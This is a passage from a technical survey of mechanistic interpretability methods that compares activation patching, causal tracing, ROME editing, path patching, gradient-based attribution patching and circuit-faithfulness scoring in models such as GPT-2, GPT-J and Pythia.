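The main alternative to a matched prompt is to keep the original prompt and add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, typically with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. This works for any fact and needs no second prompt of the same length. However, it produces unnatural states and is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than the original studies used.

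Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added noise to it. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. The matched prompt preserved this pattern but swapped the names' roles. With noise, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the clean output of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference with the matched prompt (a score of 1.04) but only about half with noise (0.49). Noise also made one duplicate-token head appear harmful, although other evidence shows that it helps.

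These results suggest that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing information about the name. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative but recommend a matched prompt wherever a suitable one exists. The results also depend on which token is changed. When they altered the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers with any combination of corruption and measure. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with almost every combination.

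### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) popularized patching with Gaussian noise, under the name causal tracing. Meng and colleagues used it to find where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) stores facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

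At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored a clean state while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs instead made no comparable difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

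To test this, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of a single MLP layer. They treated the layer's second weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table that takes a key vector $k$ for the subject and returns a value vector $Wk$ that encodes the subject's properties. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), makes a rank-one change to $W$, the smallest kind, so that the key for "Space Needle" returns a value that makes the model answer "Paris". The edits usually worked, including when the prompt was rephrased, and they took this as support for their account.

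Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing with 145 pairs of matched factual prompts. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it hardly stood out with matched prompts. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, matched prompts gave the sharper peak, so they do not conclude that the original result was an illusion.

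The choice of measure also affected the results. With matched prompts, the MLPs' total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times their effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the indirect object task with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, so a patch could hardly lower it further. The two negative name movers stood out only when effects were measured by logit difference.

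The effects that Meng and colleagues reported for MLPs came from restoring several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and summing the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum, and the single-layer peak was fairly weak. The layers may do something together that none of them can do alone, or restoring them all may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the reported effect is that of restoring the whole window, not just the layer at its centre.

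### Tracing and editing

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well a ROME edit to that layer made the model give a chosen false answer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

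ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, with other measures of success, and when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact. Tracing helped most in an artificial task where an edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, the same input as in tracing, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variance.

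Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact accumulates over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others add. If so, tracing correctly shows where a fact travels in an ordinary run, but not where an edit works best. They still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token is important, and edits there do work better on average.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the result depends on how researchers localise a fact. They agreed that methods which measure only the effect on the output are a poor guide to editing, because these methods tend to pick out components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. They looked instead for the MLP layers that add the fact to the subject's representation, and fine-tuned only those layers. They found the layers with probes for facts about which sport an athlete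 plays, and for other facts by tracing effects through the components that produce the answer.

After edits to the lookup layers changed the athletes' sports, the models gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions far more often than after edits guided by causal tracing. The lookup-layer edits were also harder to reverse. When Guo and colleagues retrained the models on half of the original facts, accuracy on the other half recovered to as much as 63% after tracing-guided edits, but only to about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. This comparison comes from one task, because relearning in the others was either too easy or too hard for every method. Guo and colleagues also tested edits more strictly than Hase and colleagues did, since an edit that changes the answer to a familiar prompt may leave the original fact elsewhere in the network.

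Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenged the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, they selected the 16 in which probes best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, while adding one to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the effect of training an edit to all the heads. Of 24 heads they edited one at a time, five were just as effective. An edit can therefore succeed in a place with no special role in the behaviour.

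*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that for any patch along one direction inside an MLP layer, some rank-one edit to the layer's weights changes the layer's output at that token in the same way. The edit is permanent and also affects other tokens, but if a patch can change the answer, an edit at the same layer usually can too. Changing the answer by either method does not show that the layer originally supplied the fact.

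Later work still does not support using tracing to choose a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further studies in which the choice of layer predicted editing success better than tracing scores did. Tracing is more consistent in identifying broader regions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and found the same early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. Edits also worked best at that token, but the best layers only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly. Other researchers still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, uses it to select a block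 of neighbouring layers to edit.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between the two directions. Suppose two components, A and B, are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and a third component combines them into the output.

An OR gate outputs 1 if either input is on. Noising A turns it off in the clean run, but B is still on, so the output stays at 1 and the effect is 0. Denoising A turns it on in the corrupted run and raises the output from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are on. Noising A now lowers the output from 1 to 0, while denoising A changes nothing because B is still off. Patching one component at a time would therefore miss both inputs of an OR gate when noising and both inputs of an AND gate when denoising.

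Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, generalise this to any component. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $M$ the component. $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ are the outputs of the two ordinary runs. $Y(a,M(a'))$ is the output on the clean prompt with $M$ at its corrupted value, and $Y(a',M(a))$ is the output on the corrupted prompt with $M$ at its clean value. Noising and denoising then measure

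$$\mathrm{NIE}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))$$

$$\mathrm{PIE}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these the natural indirect effect and the pure indirect effect. The names vary between authors, and what Meng and colleagues call the indirect effect is the PIE. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\mathrm{PIE}+\mathrm{INT}$$

$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a')$$

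INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND gate. In both cases, adding INT to the denoising effect gives the noising effect.

The same quantities also account for the total effect of changing the prompt. Let PDE, the pure direct effect, be $Y(a,M(a'))-Y(a')$, the effect of switching everything except $M$. Then

$$Y(a)-Y(a')=\mathrm{PIE}+\mathrm{PDE}+\mathrm{INT}$$

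In the OR gate, either input can produce the full effect alone, so PIE and PDE are both 1, and the interaction term corrects for counting the effect twice. In the AND gate, neither input has any effect alone, so the whole effect is interaction.

In a transformer, every component can interact with the information that bypasses it in the residual stream, because later layers receive the sum of the component's output and that information. Suppose the component and the bypass each contribute 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. If the output is their sum, INT is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If a later neuron responds only to the part of the sum above 1, it acts as an AND gate and INT is 1. If the neuron's response stops growing once the sum reaches 1, it acts as an OR gate and INT is −1.

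For smooth functions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in the bypass, and $\bar{H}$ contains the second derivatives of the output measure, averaged over the states between the four runs. These derivatives measure how nonlinear the later computation is. The interaction is therefore zero if changing the prompt doesn't affect the component or doesn't affect the bypass, or if the effects of the two changes add, as they do when the later computation is linear.

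The interaction also tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activity, which may be why some benchmarks hardly show it. For example, some use Tracr, a program that compiles short algorithms into transformer weights so that researchers can test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component they measured. Success on these networks is therefore weak evidence that a method will handle interaction in a trained model.

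### How the rankings differ in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by noising and by denoising. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the unrelated-names version gave a correlation of 0.15. The lowest correlation, 0.10, came from GPT-2 XL on completing phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

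The circuit for indirect object identification shows which heads each ranking misses. These are average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt:

| Head | Role in the circuit | Noising (NIE) | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
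| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup name mover | 0.113 | 0.481 | −0.368 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | 1.236 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Duplicate token | 0.544 | 0.000 | 0.544 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | 0.365 |

Noising underrates heads whose effects other heads can replace or oppose, the same condition that produces self-repair. The two strongest name movers under denoising rank only 12th and 142nd of 144 heads under noising, and the one ranked 142nd even appears harmful. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers fall from ranks between 4 and 12 under denoising to ranks between 15 and 128 under noising.

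Denoising misses heads whose outputs are used by later heads. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising. A corrupted prompt with three different names contains no repetition for these heads to detect. It also contains neither Mary nor John, so even if a restored signal changed where the name movers attend, they would have no Mary to copy. Restoring a name mover's own output does supply Mary's name, because that output comes from the clean prompt.

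Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction but does not solve the problem. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the two rankings nearly agree, but noising ranks all four induction heads below the top 26. One of these heads ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the interaction instead of trying to remove it. The measurement requires only the outputs of the two ordinary runs and the two patched runs. The interaction's sign is a clue to a head's role but isn't enough to establish it. The S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, but the first group helps the model and the second harms it. The averages also obscure differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the absolute value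 of its mean.

### Sets of components

Researchers often patch a whole set of components together, for example when they test a circuit by disabling everything outside it. Effects measured one component at a time need not add up to the joint effect. Let $Y(C)$ be the output on the clean prompt when every component in the set $C$ has its corrupted value, and let $Y(\varnothing)$ be the ordinary clean output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

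$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)=\sum_{M\in C}\mathrm{NIE}(M)+\sum_{T\subseteq C,\;|T|\geq 2}\mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

The second sum has one cross-interaction term for every subset of two or more components:

$$\mathrm{xINT}(T)=-\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,Y(R)$$

For two components, the term is

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B)=Y(A)+Y(B)-Y(A,B)-Y(\varnothing)$$

Mean ablation of two MLP layers in GPT-2 small illustrates this on the task with years. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the measure by 0.374 and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is the difference between 1.107 and the sum of the two separate effects, which is 0.216. It is positive because the two layers partly do the same work, so each matters more when the other is missing.

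xINT has the opposite sign to INT, the measure for a single component. For the inputs of an OR gate, xINT is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1, whereas INT was −1. For an AND gate, xINT is 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, because each single ablation already destroys the output and adding the two effects counts the same loss twice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative xINT in all 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head and one duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. This fits the order in which the heads work, since without the S-inhibition head, the signal that the earlier head detects has one fewer way to reach the name movers.

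When the sets are large, ablating more heads can do less damage. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads together, using activity from prompts with unrelated names, lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and did less damage than the smaller ablation on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Only heads move information between positions, so with all of them patched, the last position receives exactly what it would on the corrupted prompt. The model should then have no general preference between Mary and John. Ablating only the circuit does more damage because the remaining heads push the model toward the wrong name.

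When the circuit is intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help. When the circuit is already ablated, ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. The difference between these two effects, −2.52, is the cross-interaction between the two groups. This is a problem for the common practice of judging a circuit by how much damage its removal does, because the 4.75 measured that way includes harm done by heads outside the circuit.

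Cross-interactions also complicate the account of backup heads. If a head backs up the name movers, ablating the name movers should increase the effect of ablating that head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no increase for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, although all three have negative INT. Some of the other backups did show the increase. The effect of ablating one grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). A negative INT therefore shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model has clean input, but not which components are responsible. The replacement value may matter here, as in the dose experiments, because patched name movers still write a name, though an unrelated one.

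Testing components in pairs can miss interactions among three or more. Suppose three components feed an OR gate. Ablating any one or two of them has no effect, so every individual effect and every pairwise term is 0, and only the three-way term is 1. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of two or more, and in a model that repeats its layers, each repetition can add more members to the set. Researchers therefore usually test a few groups of components that they suspect have the same function, as Wang and colleagues did when they ablated the name movers together and discovered the backups.

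## Patching single paths and estimating patches with gradients

Patching a head changes the input to every later component, so the result does not show which of them passed the change on to the answer. Path patching isolates one connection by changing the head's output only in the input to a chosen later component. Even a small model has tens of thousands of connections, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead of running every patch. The estimates can be badly wrong, and they often determine which connections a published circuit includes.

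### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the indirect object circuit backwards from the logits. The experiment needs a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver, such as the query of a later head. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the altered prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
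3. Run the original prompt again with the sender at its altered output and all other heads held at their original outputs. The MLPs and layer normalisation recompute as usual. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with that value, and let everything after it recompute.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass blocks every path through another head. In the fourth pass the sender produces its ordinary output again, so any change in the answer must come through the receiver.

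After finding the name movers, Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that control where the name movers attend. They concentrated on the name movers' queries, because the model computes the key at Mary's position before the sentence repeats a name, so that key probably carries little information about the task. They patched the path from each earlier head to these queries, using activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads, clearly lowered the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues patched all four paths together, the name movers attended less to Mary and more to the first "John". This is the evidence that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers.

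They then patched the four heads' whole outputs from sentences that changed one piece of information at a time. Reversing the information about the repeated name's position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the information about the name itself lowered it only to 1.77. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The heads therefore mostly pass on a position. The position seems to be relative, since outputs from sentences with extra words at the start worked just as well.

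Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$. Giving every occurrence of the input its own copy turns this into

$$f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

Each copy now feeds exactly one path. To test whether certain paths matter, a researcher gives those paths the original input and all the others a different one. If the output hardly changes, the chosen paths are enough to produce it. The number of paths in such a network doubles with every layer, reaching 4,096 for twelve layers, and it would double again each time a layer is repeated.

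Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a small attention-only model. In that account, an early head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head attends to the token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. The paths in this account scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% means no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means reproducing the model's loss on every token. Adding paths through other first-layer heads and through several recent tokens raised the score to 55.2%. One of the induction heads also tended to repeat earlier tokens whatever came before them, and including the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%.

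A high score shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient to produce the behaviour. If the behaviour depended on a majority vote among identical components, any set containing most of them would score 100%, and the researcher would miss the rest.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Conmy and colleagues automated the search through them with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which patches connections and prunes those that hardly affect the output. Each test still requires a forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, far too many to patch one by one.

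Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all these runs with a linear estimate. If $a$ is a component's activity and $M$ is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of a noising patch is

$$\hat{\Delta}=(a_{\text{corrupted}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla_a M(a_{\text{clean}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the measure changes with each coordinate of the activity. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activities, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradients for every component at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. In GPT-2 small, this takes three passes instead of more than 32,000.

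The estimate assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. Attention often violates this assumption. When only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid function of the match score between query and key, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the match score falls from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −0.02, which misses almost all of the drop in attention.

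Layer normalisation can cause the same error when a patch is large. If one component supplies most of the residual stream, making its output slightly larger or smaller hardly changes the rescaled state, so the gradient is close to zero. But removing the output would change the state a great deal.

Kramár and colleagues identify another source of error, which arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a component may raise the measure directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is only 0.01. They worry most about underestimates like this one, because a researcher can catch an overestimate by patching the highest-ranked components directly, but will probably never check a component near the bottom of the list.

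### Repairs

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all heads together. To counter cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example above, blocking the layer that carries the negative effect gives an estimate of 1.0, so the average is no longer close to zero.

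In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. The correction for attention accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation differs from prompt to prompt. They also patched random subsets of the lower-ranked components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

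Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), scores the connection from $u$ to $v$ as

$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and $m$ is usually 5. Averaging the slope of the attention curve over five points in this way gives −0.78, much closer to the true −0.88. The example blends match scores, whereas the method blends embeddings, so the example shows only why more points help.

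On all six tasks tested in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects of real patches, and more closely than EAP scores did, though their absolute errors were not consistently smaller. EAP-IG improved on EAP mainly by ranking the few most important connections better. On subject-verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, and its circuits with fewer than 1,000 connections did not work at all.

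Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion to the linear estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2=\hat{\Delta}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's activity and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the measure. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the component's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network (a correlation of 0.04), and corrections based on the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse.

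For a large patch, they divide the change into steps and correct each one. In the attention example, a single correction gives only −0.10, but five steps give −0.92. Their measurements on real models show a similar benefit. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The integrated gradients here use ten points and change one head at a time, unlike EAP-IG.

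| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, later years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
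| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

The correction worked well for indirect objects in most models, but in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error. For facts, where the corrupted prompt contained a random token, large errors remained after every repair.

An error of this kind can change which heads are included in a circuit. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 is one of Wang and colleagues' previous-token heads. Real patching ranks it 7th by its effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

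The correction also uses up much of the compute that the gradient estimate saves. It takes two backward passes per head per prompt, while patching the head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components that a reliability score flags, but the score contains the same second-order term as the correction. For a short list of suspicious heads, direct patching looks like the simpler check.

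### Scoring a whole circuit

After scoring the connections, a researcher selects a small set, called a circuit, and tests whether it can do the task alone. Hanna and colleagues run the clean prompt but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. Components in the circuit compute normally from whatever mixture of inputs they receive. The circuit's faithfulness is measured on the same scale as a denoising patch, where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run.

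Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that reach 0.85 with 1% or 2% of the connections. On the indirect-object task, circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 0.8, while those chosen by EAP or EAP-IG with the logit difference levelled off at about 0.6.

Researchers have also judged search methods by how many components the circuits they find share with a published circuit. This overlap is a poor substitute for faithfulness, because one missing connection can disable a circuit that otherwise looks right. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

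The published circuits are not a reliable standard either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that a head in Pythia-160M, which earlier work had labelled a previous-token head, attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit were complete, the two logit differences should match after the removal. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced no large gap, but a search found sets whose removal left the logit differences 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

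Miller and colleagues point out that the choice of ablation changes the circuit's task as well as its score. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include the parts that work out that a name should come next, while under mean ablation it only has to choose the name. They conclude that comparing a new circuit with a published one can mislead if researchers used different ablations to find them.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) standardises tests of how well methods locate circuits and causal variables. Zhang and Wang report that their correction improves circuit-faithfulness scores on MIB. But a method suited to this kind of test can still estimate the effects of single components poorly. GIM, a gradient method aimed at the faithfulness of connections, estimated these effects less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang compared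 them.

### Stability under resampling

Most studies report one circuit from one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit as an estimate that would differ with another sample. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the whole circuit search on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 would score 80/120, or 0.67.

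Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits varied greatly, in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The gradient estimates cause only part of this variation. When they patched every connection exactly on the indirect object task, the effect of a single connection still differed widely between prompts. EAP and EAP-IG add their own errors, and the selection step can magnify both sources of variation. If the cutoff is 0.050, a connection that scores 0.051 in one sample and 0.049 in the next will enter only the first circuit, although its estimated effect has hardly changed.

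Rewording the prompts, changing the corruption or averaging the scores differently also produced different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes. A stable circuit could still be wrong, since a method that always underestimates a saturated head's effect will leave that head out of the circuit.

### High scores and recovered mechanisms

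Better search helps only if better circuits get higher scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also did better on new prompts, which on most tasks meant giving the same answers as the intact model. The score compared the circuit's full output probabilities with the model's.

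Geng and colleagues ran several search methods on four tasks in trained language models. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 15.9% of pairs from EAP, 24.4% from EAP-IG and 20.6% from ACDC. The average loss was only about one to two percentage points. They used the same kind of replacement in both tests, so some of these reversals probably occur because matching all the probabilities is different from matching the top answer.

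Zero ablation caused much larger failures. The test used the task of completing a year, with circuits made by randomly swapping connections in and out of a published one. The worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. In those reversals, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

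Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the altered signals that a circuit receives during the test, which may suit a worse circuit better. They selected 100 persistent cases and restored some of the connections outside both circuits to their ordinary values. In 96 cases, the better circuit then got the better score. In 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. Some successes may be due to chance, since they allowed up to 50 attempts per case, but a success also had to hold on new prompts. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuits could not compute themselves, so the result supports the explanation but does not provide a better score.

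Geng and colleagues judged circuits only by their answers, so even the better circuit in a pair may not be the model's mechanism. A claim about mechanism should also predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model wrongly preferred John 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. These results matched the prediction, but Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. Their account of the circuit also does not cover the S-inhibition heads' attention to the second "Mary".

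## Patching directions and testing whole hypotheses

Patching can show that a component carries information the answer depends on, but not which variable it holds. A head that matters in the Mary and John example might carry the name, its position or the fact that it occurred before. To test a more specific claim, researchers write the computation they think the network performs as a small program and match its variables with parts of the network. They then check whether changing a part has the effect the program predicts. The parts are often directions in activation space that researchers find by training, and critics ask whether the training finds a variable the network already uses or creates a new one.

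### Swapping one variable

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. It might first compute $S=i+j$ and then add $k$, or first compute $T=j+k$ and then add $i$. Both programs return the right sum for every input, so we cannot distinguish them by looking at the network's ordinary outputs.

An interchange intervention can test whether part of a network that adds three numbers holds $S$, the sum of the first two, or $T$, the sum of the last two. The researcher runs the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but gives that part the value it has on a source input, such as (4, 5, 2). If the part holds $S$, its value becomes 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds $T$, its value becomes 7 and the output should be 1 + 7 = 8. Both predictions differ from the network's normal outputs, which are 6 for the base and 11 for the source. This makes the test stricter than ordinary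 patching, which checks only whether the output moves toward the source's answer.

In the earlier example from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the output ignores the unit that holds $i+j$. Setting that unit to 9 leaves the output at 6, so the unit does not serve as $S$. In a network whose output adds two hidden units, one holding $i+j$ and the other holding $k$, the same swap gives 12.

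A program is a causal abstraction of a network if swaps like this always have the same result in both:

$$N\big(b;\,H\leftarrow H(s)\big)=A\big(b;\,V\leftarrow V(s)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the program, $V$ is one of its variables, $N$ is the network, $H$ is the part of the network matched with $V$, and $b$ and $s$ are the base and source inputs. If the program has several variables, researchers can swap in values from several sources at once. Trained networks seldom match a program exactly, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps for which the program's and network's outputs agree. An IIA of 100% shows agreement only on the swaps tested.

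### Learning which directions to swap

A network doesn't have to store each variable in its own neuron. Suppose the two hidden units hold $0.6S+0.8k$ and $0.8S-0.6k$, and the output is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, which again equals $S+k$. The hidden state is (4.2, 0.6) on the base input and (7, 6) on the source. Replacing the first unit's base value with its source value gives an output of 9.92, and doing the same for the second unit gives 7.08. Replacing only $S$ would give 12, so neither unit holds $S$.

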